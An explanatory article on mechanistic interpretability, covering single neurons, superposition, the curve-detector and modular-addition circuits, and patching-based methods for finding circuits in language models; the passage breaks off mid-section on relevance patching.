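# Isolating circuits and interpreting single neurons in trained neural networks

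## What circuits and neurons are, and what it means to isolate one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the steps by which a trained network tells two breeds of dog apart or puts a plural verb after a plural noun. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover those steps from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software by taking it apart, guessing what each part does, and then testing the guess.

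Circuits researchers pick one behaviour of a network, look for the small part of the network that produces it, and try to explain that part without first explaining the whole. Much of the programme comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a group at OpenAI who had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Whether the approach can work depends on whether a part can be understood apart from the rest of the network. A fuel pump still pumps when it is taken out of the car, but a clause taken out of a contract may mean very little without the definitions on page one. It isn't obvious which of these a piece of a neural network resembles.

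### A layer of neurons

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example. The previous layer's outputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

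Image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In these networks, "neuron" usually means that set of weights together with the activations it produces, one for each position.

### Inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From there on every token position has its own running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in:

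stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, passes it through its own matrices and adds the result to the stream. One test sentence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the unfinished "The athlete that the managers like". The next word should be "does" rather than "do", because the subject, "athlete", is singular. The model predicts that word at the position of "like", four words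 after "athlete", so at least one attention head has to bring forward the information that the subject is singular.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block is a layer of neurons that processes each position separately. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe its neurons as pattern detectors, each of which sets the strength of one output vector. That vector is fixed after training, and only the activation that multiplies it changes. Understanding a neuron in a language model therefore requires finding out which inputs increase its activation and what it then adds to the residual stream.

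Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 442,368 MLP neurons (36 layers of 12,288), according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues what happens when someone pushes each neuron up or down. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have therefore already written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

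### The gated neuron

Many recent models, including the Llama and OLMo families, use neurons with two sets of input weights instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out what a single such neuron adds to the residual stream *x*:

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as in the example above. The first factor is the gate, the second is often called the up-projection, and w_out is the output vector. The neuron's activation is the product of the gate and the up-projection. Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to z for large positive z and dips slightly below zero for negative z, with a minimum of about −0.28.

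A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron's can be, because its up-projection can be positive or negative. A few made-up values show how the signs combine.

| Gate | Up-projection | Swish(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

When a neuron's activation is negative, it subtracts its output vector, and sometimes this is how it has its useful effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards "John" this way, since its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

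Small activations can matter too. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". Its two sets of input weights are very similar, so they expected the gate and up-projection to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. But in 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the up-projection negative, which makes the activation negative. They found no obvious pattern in the cases where both were positive. The neuron made sense only when both were negative, about 17% of the time. In those cases, its largest activations tended to come where "again" was a likely next word, such as right after "once", a pattern that a researcher looking only at the neuron's strongest activations overall would have missed.

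### Features, directions and circuits

A car dashboard can help explain the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the dashboard has four warning lamps and the car has six faults to report. Four lamps are too few to give each fault its own, but they make six different pairs, so the designer can assign each fault a different pair.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a passage is Python code. No one has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and were tentative even about the one they preferred.

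A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The simplest case is a single neuron, and the sum of two neurons is also a direction. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

It makes sense to try single neurons before other directions because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage features to line up with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream has no such special axes. If all its coordinates were rotated, and the matrices that read from or write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically, so there is little point in interpreting its individual coordinates.

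A polysemantic neuron responds to several inputs that seem unrelated. On the dashboard, each lamp belongs to three pairs, so it lights up for three different faults. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

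Superposition is the storing of more features in a layer than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions, as when six faults share four lamps. This works as long as the faults rarely coincide. If two of them light all four lamps, the driver can't tell which two, since three different pairs would do it. Elhage and colleagues call this confusion interference, and they showed that small artificial networks use superposition despite it when features are rare enough. For real networks, superposition is a contested hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network he and Olah had studied six years earlier.

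A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, much as a mechanic who had watched the lamps on thousands of trips might translate them back into a short list of faults. In symbols,

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one dictionary entry, and nearly all the f's are zero on any given input. The training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the f's. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. Each entry is a learned feature. Whether the original network uses it as a unit is a further question.

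A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is proposed as the cause of a behaviour. Its nodes are units, and its edges are the units' influences on each other. In the car, it would be only the wiring from the oil sensor to lamps one and two. The term has broadened a little since 2020. Olah and colleagues mostly meant fewer than a dozen features joined by the network's own weights. Arora and colleagues work with circuits that are specific to a particular task as much as to the network. These circuits contain roughly 100 to 200 neurons, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, and the edges can differ from input to input.

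### The three claims of 2020

*Zoom In* put forward three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and people can understand them.
2. Weights join features into circuits, which people can understand as well.
3. Similar features and circuits turn up in different models trained on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims held up, but the last, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues had several detailed cases for features and circuits, including a family of neurons that detect curves, but for universality they had only what they called anecdotes, a couple of simple detectors that recurred in image networks of different designs. They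 thought circuits research would survive if universality failed, but as a different kind of science, one that studied a few important models instead of building a catalogue that applied to all models.

The claim about features has needed the most revision. Sharkey and colleagues report in their 2025 review that some features need more than one dimension, that attention heads are polysemantic too, and that some representations may be spread over several heads or layers. A network may still have understandable parts, but they needn't match the components in its architecture diagram.

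The argument for starting small has aged better, I think it is fair to say, than any of the three claims.

The case for isolating circuits is that claims about them can be tested, whereas claims about a whole network are hard to make precise and harder to refute. A claim about a dozen neurons implies what will happen if someone edits a particular weight, and anyone can make the edit and check. If the circuit is small enough, the claim becomes a mathematical one. Bricken and colleagues also argue that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the network, so nobody can search it without first splitting the network into parts that can be understood separately.

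The drawback is that researchers can learn little about the model as a whole from such small claims. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, a hope that remains unfulfilled. Anthropic's interpretability team long made full decomposition its main goal, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift more to urgency than to any proof that decomposition fails.

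### What isolating a part requires

Suppose a researcher claims that 100 neurons make a model continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Saying that these neurons can be understood in isolation means making at least three claims about them.

One is sufficiency, which means that the part is enough to produce the behaviour when the rest carries no information. To check this, the researcher leaves the 100 neurons unchanged and sets every other neuron to its average activation over many sentences, which removes the information those other neurons carried about this sentence. If the model still prefers "are" by the usual margin, the 100 neurons are sufficient. The measure of sufficiency is called faithfulness.

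A part is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. To test this, the researcher sets the 100 neurons to their average values and leaves the others alone. If the 100 neurons are necessary, the preference for "are" should disappear. Completeness measures how much of the preference remains.

The last requirement is that each unit's meaning be stable across all the inputs the researcher claims the explanation covers. A neuron labelled "plural subject" should not track plural subjects in half the sentences and legal prose in the other half. The neuron for cats and cars could still serve in an explanation that covers only photographs of animals, where it would track only cats.

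Any of these can hold without the others. If two groups of neurons can each produce "are", either group is sufficient and neither is necessary, because the model can still produce the word when one is deleted. Something similar seems to be common with facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Neurons can therefore have readable meanings without any small group of them being necessary. Necessity also comes in degrees. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier with a unit for snow, where deleting the unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

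A part can also be necessary but useless on its own. An attention head that carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the sentence doesn't help unless a later part uses that information to raise the score of the right verb. Feucht and Bau give a related example from a network that generates images. Turning up its "door" units adds extra doors where a door makes sense, but not in the sky, so the effect of those units depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

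Stable meaning is the easiest of the three to assume without checking, because switching neurons off doesn't test it. The experiment on "The parents" gives the same results whatever labels the researcher attaches to the 100 neurons. A circuit might pass both tests on a set of simple template sentences while its neurons do something else entirely in ordinary prose. Olah and colleagues had seven separate lines of evidence for curve detectors and still couldn't rule out that some rare second kind of image also activates them.

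It can also be unclear what counts as one meaning. The "John" neuron becomes active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it does one thing when judged by what it adds to the residual stream. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what the researcher counts as a single concept, and they prefer to classify neurons by the computations they take part in. Much of the late-2026 dispute over how interpretable neurons are depends on what counts as a single concept.

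## Two small subnetworks explained from their weights

Ten neurons in layer 3b of the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curved edges. Each responds most strongly to curves in its own orientation, such as an arch or a bowl. The network learned these curve detectors while being trained only to name the object in a photograph.

Curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The connection from an early detector to a later one is a small grid of weights, here 5 × 5, with one weight for each nearby position where the early detector might be active. Olah and colleagues plotted these grids and found that the weights formed recognisable shapes. If both detectors respond most to an arch, the positive weights form an arch, so a small piece of the right curve raises the later neuron's activation at any point where the full curve should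 pass. If the early detector responds most to a bowl instead, the weights along the arch are negative, so any bowl-shaped piece there lowers the later neuron's activation.

This inhibition probably explains a difference that *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports between the layers. The early detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and the ones in 3b don't. The weights also rotate with the detector's orientation, so someone who understands the arch detector already understands most of how the other nine work.

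The grids simplify the network a little. Many of these connections pass through two sets of weights with a ReLU in between. Olah and colleagues ignored the ReLU and multiplied the two sets together.

### The seven arguments

People are good at seeing shapes in grids of numbers, so the plots alone are weak evidence. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* works through several of them in detail for neuron 3b:379.

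1. Researchers can adjust an image to raise a neuron's activation as far as possible, a method called feature visualization. For these neurons the result is always a curve, even when the procedure rewards variety. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, which makes this evidence of cause and not just correlation. But it only covers the strongest activations.
2. Photographs that strongly activate the neurons contain curves in the expected orientation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels matched them well. Many of the strongest examples for 3b:379 were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector, but tracing the activation back through the previous layer showed that the curves were responsible.
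3. The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves. Simple drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the corner became rounder.
4. If someone gradually rotates a photograph that activates one detector, that detector's activation fades and the next one in the family becomes active.
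5. The incoming weights amount to a sensible method for detecting curves, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them of a second cause of activation.
6. The later neurons that use the curve detectors' output respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals, and they use it in the expected way.
7. Researchers who understand the circuit should be able to build one. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. Its neurons behaved much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

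The hand-built network is the most convincing of these, because a wrong explanation of the arch-shaped grid of weights, however plausible, is unlikely to produce a working curve detector. The experiment proves that the algorithm works, but not that InceptionV1 uses nothing else. The hand-built network also lacked the original's tolerance for different colours and textures.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and a rare second cause of activation remains possible. The data on 3b:379 suggest how much of the neuron's activation such a cause could explain. The neuron is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. When Cammarata and his co-authors weighted each case by the size of the activation, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the total activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise,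 and many of the images labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves. That may well be right, but 45% is a lot to explain this way. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neuron's general behaviour better than its response to any particular image.

The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the range of orientations, and some neurons that respond to two orientations help fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found additional curve detectors in these gaps that weren't apparent from single neurons.

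There is now some evidence that similar circuits exist outside InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes one in a vision transformer, a very different kind of image network. There too, line detectors combine into a curve detector, which then helps form a more complex detector.

### Dog heads facing left and right

Olah and colleagues also traced a longer circuit, across four layers of InceptionV1, that recognises dog heads. One pathway handles heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway handles heads facing right. The two inhibit each other at each step, and some neurons at the end combine them to respond to a head facing either way. This orderly structure is striking because the network could have responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. The evidence is weaker than for curves, because some connections bypass the two pathways and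 Olah and colleagues had yet to test their account by editing the weights when they described the circuit.

### Addition as rotation

The curve circuit explains why certain neurons activate, but none of the seven arguments measures how much InceptionV1's output depends on those neurons. An explanation of a small transformer that does modular addition also covers how the model produces its output.

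Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1 because counting restarts after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

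Nanda and colleagues worked out the following procedure from the weights. In general terms, the network adds a and b modulo p.

1. The network turns a into the two numbers cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. As a runs from 0 to p − 1, the point goes around k times, so each coordinate rises and falls as a wave. The network uses a few different values of k, called frequencies.
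2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points into one for a + b. If A and B are the two angles, 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, the standard identities are cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). If C is the angle 2πkc/p, this equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The values of cos C and sin C never change for a given c, so the network can store them as weights and this step takes only multiplying and adding.
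4. The network adds up the scores from all the frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Suppose p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1. Each step around the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same as 144 degrees, the position of 2. The table gives the score for each answer and shows how the scores change if the network also uses k = 2.

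| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, 2, but adding the second widens its lead over the closest wrong answers from 0.69 to 2.5, because different wrong answers score highest at each frequency. Using more than one frequency matters much more when p = 113, because with any single frequency the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong ones score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

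A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million scores the network produces across all pairs of inputs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using waves of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those 433 activations with the formula's values, accuracy didn't change and the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, rose by only 3%.

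The neurons' output reaches the scores almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Two experiments tested whether these directions were sufficient and necessary. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. The 79 neurons that don't fit the formula haven't been explained individually, but they account for little of the behaviour.

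The explanation also accounted for grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise the training examples and then, thousands of steps later, abruptly start getting new ones right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit formed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

### Clocks and pizzas

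In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that another network trained on the same task might not learn the same procedure. They trained many small transformers to add modulo 59. Some seemed to use the procedure above, which they named the Clock. Others seemed to use one they called the Pizza, because it works with points inside the circle as well as on its edge.

A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example with 3 and 4, the midpoint is at 252 degrees, halfway between 216 and 288. Doubling that gives 504 again, so the midpoint carries the information about the sum. The advantage is that taking an average requires no multiplication, and the doubling needs little more than absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce. The score for each answer becomes

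|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 3 and 4 it is 0.81, so all the scores shrink a little and 2 still has the highest. But when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the information about their sum is lost. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The network avoids this problem by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

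Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in that network. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock formula.

The procedure a network learned depended on its width and on how much freedom its attention heads had. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers, 12% or less did. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, which included lines and three-dimensional curves, for later work.

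Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks' solutions differ less than they seem to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies support. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The trained networks matched this prediction, including both the supposed Clocks and the Pizzas.

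Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock doesn't arise naturally. They examined 703 trained networks, along with two that Zhong and colleagues had released as a Clock and a Pizza. In both released networks, the inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc, as the Pizza requires, whereas a Clock should produce only the rim.

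Most of the 2023 explanation still holds. Everyone agrees that these networks turn numbers into waves, and the formula for the scores still fits. The disagreement is over whether, in step 2, the attention heads multiply the waves together or the waves are simply added and the neurons do the rest of the computation. It also depends on what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the differences between the networks to those between two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. That comparison seems reasonable for explaining how networks solve the task in general, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the details, because a Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers and a Clock doesn't.

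According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up with, so it was chance that Nanda and colleagues found 14 and 35 rather than another pair.

### What made these cases easy

Both subnetworks took a lot of work to explain. *Curve Detectors* reports that studying the curve-detector family took months instead of the expected week, and Nanda and colleagues also report a large amount of manual work. But both subnetworks had advantages that most circuits in a language model lack.

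The addition network is tiny and does only one thing, so researchers didn't have to separate the circuit from the rest of the model. It has so few possible inputs that they can check every one. InceptionV1 is larger and accepts any image, but its curve detectors are only a few layers from the input, and researchers can draw as many test curves as they like. Most of InceptionV1's neurons are harder to test this way, and some, like the one that responds to both cats and cars, don't have a single obvious meaning to test.

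People also already knew how to describe both computations exactly. An orientation and a radius specify a curve, and the addition circuit uses standard trigonometric identities. This may have mattered more than small size, since the networks that Zhong and colleagues couldn't explain were as small as the ones they could, and had as few inputs.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives another example by extending the Clock analysis to multiplication modulo a prime. It notes that earlier researchers had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 2⁵, or 2 modulo 5. A simple wave in the exponents looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order, so a researcher who doesn't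 reorder them can miss it, even in a small network.

Knowing the maths can also suggest the wrong circuit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for questions such as "What month is six months after August?", where the obvious guess is a circle with 12 positions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the same machinery in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in one MLP block do the addition using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model reuses these neurons for months, weekdays and plain sums.

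## Finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour

Researchers have to find a circuit in a language model before they can explain it. Most of the neurons in Qwen3-8B, for example, probably don't affect whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is".

Researchers first choose a behaviour, pairs of inputs, a metric and a kind of unit. They then score the units and keep the best ones.

### Choosing what to compare

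The behaviour has to be narrow enough to have a clear right answer, and the model has to be able to produce that answer. "Good grammar" is too broad, but choosing between "are" and "is" after a short subject is narrow enough. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, reports that GPT-2 small gets 92% right on simple sentences about who received a gift, but only 3% on easy school science questions, so there is little point in looking for a science circuit in that model.

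The next step is to write contrast pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Both prompts are in English and need a verb next, so a neuron that responds to either of these shared properties has about the same activation on both. Swapping its activations between the prompts therefore has almost no effect on the output, and the search does not select it.

The choice of prompt pair determines what the search can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Contrasting it with a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while contrasting it with an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with the language. They recommend small differences between prompts for exploring and a wider range of differences for confirming a circuit.

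Good pairs also rule out shortcuts. Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates, one of which pairs "The athlete that the managers like" with "The athletes that the managers like". The nearer noun, "managers", is plural in both, so a neuron that tracks only the nearest noun gets no score. For each template, they used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 others to evaluate it.

The prompts in a pair usually have to line up token by token. This is easy with templates, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that it is much harder with natural text or multi-step reasoning. Arora and colleagues had some success without contrast prompts by comparing each activation with zero. Another option is to add random noise to the input, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the way the input is changed can affect the results, and recommends replacing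 words instead.

### The metric and the units

For subject-verb agreement, the usual metric is the logit difference:

m = logit("are") − logit("is")

The logit difference between the two verbs is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a neuron that signals that some verb comes next. It also changes smoothly, so it detects units that contribute a little without changing the model's answer, which accuracy does not detect. Heimersheim and Nanda note a different problem with probability, which is that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

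The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equals 3 on "The parents" and −3 on "The parent". If a researcher working with the second prompt damages the model so badly that it gives both verbs the same logit, the difference rises from −3 to 0, which looks like a shift halfway towards "are". Checking the two logits separately exposes the damage. Researchers can instead use the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token, but it also reflects changes unrelated to the verb.

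The units can be layers, attention heads, MLP blocks or single neurons. Testing large units takes little compute but leaves a lot unexplained. A researcher who learns that one MLP block in Qwen3-8B matters still has to find out which of its thousands of neurons matter. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to smaller units.

Treating each token position separately multiplies the work, but it can show where each step of the computation happens. In Arora and colleagues' circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the top neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were generally in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. The top neurons at "cars", just before the verb, were in very late layers and tracked its form.

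Researchers can also search for the edges between units. Edges give more information about how the circuit works, but there are many more edges than units. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges between its heads and MLP blocks, according to *Beyond Patching*. Arora and colleagues limited their search to the top 1,000 neurons and still had up to 500,000 candidate edges per sentence.

### Patching in both directions

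Patching tests a unit by swapping its activation between the two prompts. Let x be the clean prompt, "The parents", and x′ the contrast prompt, "The parent". Write u(x) for the activation of unit u on x, and m(x; u ← a) for the logit difference when the model runs on x with that unit's activation replaced by a. The swap can go either way:

effect of removing u = m(x) − m(x; u ← u(x′))

effect of restoring u = m(x′; u ← u(x)) − m(x′)

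Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent". A researcher runs the model on "The parents" but sets this neuron to 0.5, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 2.5, so the effect of removing the neuron is 0.5. To measure the effect of restoring it, the researcher runs the model on "The parent" but sets the neuron to 2.0.

Removal tests whether the unit is necessary, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient. The two can give very different results for the same circuit. If one head passes the subject's number to a later neuron that makes "are" more likely, removing either one damages the behaviour. Restoring the neuron may be enough to bring "are" back, because its clean activation already reflects what the head did on the clean prompt. Restoring the head alone may do nothing if the neuron also needs some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say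 that a successful restoration finds a cross-section of the circuit, not necessarily all of it.

Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the unit. If removing a head lowers the preference for "are", the head might be raising "are" itself or passing information to a later neuron that does. Path patching separates the two by changing only what one unit, B, receives directly from another, A. Because the residual stream is a sum, this takes one subtraction and one addition:

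new input to B = stream − A(x) + A(x′)

Every other unit still receives A's clean output. If the logit difference falls about as much as it did when A was patched everywhere, most of A's effect goes through B.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) turns edge patching into a search. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts with the whole graph and tries removing edges one at a time. An edge stays out if the metric remains within a chosen tolerance of the full model's value, and the edges left at the end form the circuit. Each test keeps the earlier removals in place, so ACDC detects some interactions that separate patches miss, but its result can depend on the order of the tests. *MechRL* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a trained policy that chooses which edges of GPT-2 small to cut. After training on twelve behaviours, the policy also worked on one it hadn't been trained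 on.

Exact patching takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate run of the model for each unit and each pair. Testing all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B at three token positions on 300 pairs would take about 400 million runs.

### Estimating the patches with gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which the metric would change if an activation changed slightly. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, produces this rate for every unit at once. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, multiplies the rate by the size of the swap:

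score of u = (u(x) − u(x′)) × ∂m/∂u, with the gradient taken on x

If the gradient for the neuron above is 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, close to the exact effect of 0.5. Each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 900 passes replace the 400 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this method to edges, multiplying the change in one unit's output by the gradient at the next unit's input.

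The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate throughout the swap, and it can be very inaccurate when this assumption fails. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the scores were useless as a guide to the exact effects.

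The error comes mostly from the layers after the patched unit, as Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found. Correcting only for the bend in the unit's own nonlinear function made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. Their correction includes the rest of the network. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the estimated change in the metric becomes

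gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The second term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Zhang and Wang suggest computing it only for units that a reliability check flags. Splitting the swap into five smaller steps, with a correction at each, reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

#### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients take the gradient at several points between the contrast and the clean input and use the average:

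score of u = (u(x) − u(x′)) × average of ∂m/∂u along the path

EAP-IG can follow different paths between the two prompts. EAP-IG-inputs blends their token vectors, so all the units change together, while EAP-IG-activations blends the activations themselves, one layer at a time. With the five steps that Mueller and colleagues used, EAP-IG-inputs needs about five passes per pair of prompts, and EAP-IG-activations needs five per layer, or 160 for a model with 32 layers.

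#### RelP

RelP, or relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It treats some parts of the network as constants, frozen at their values on the clean prompt, so that what remains is simpler to take a gradient through:

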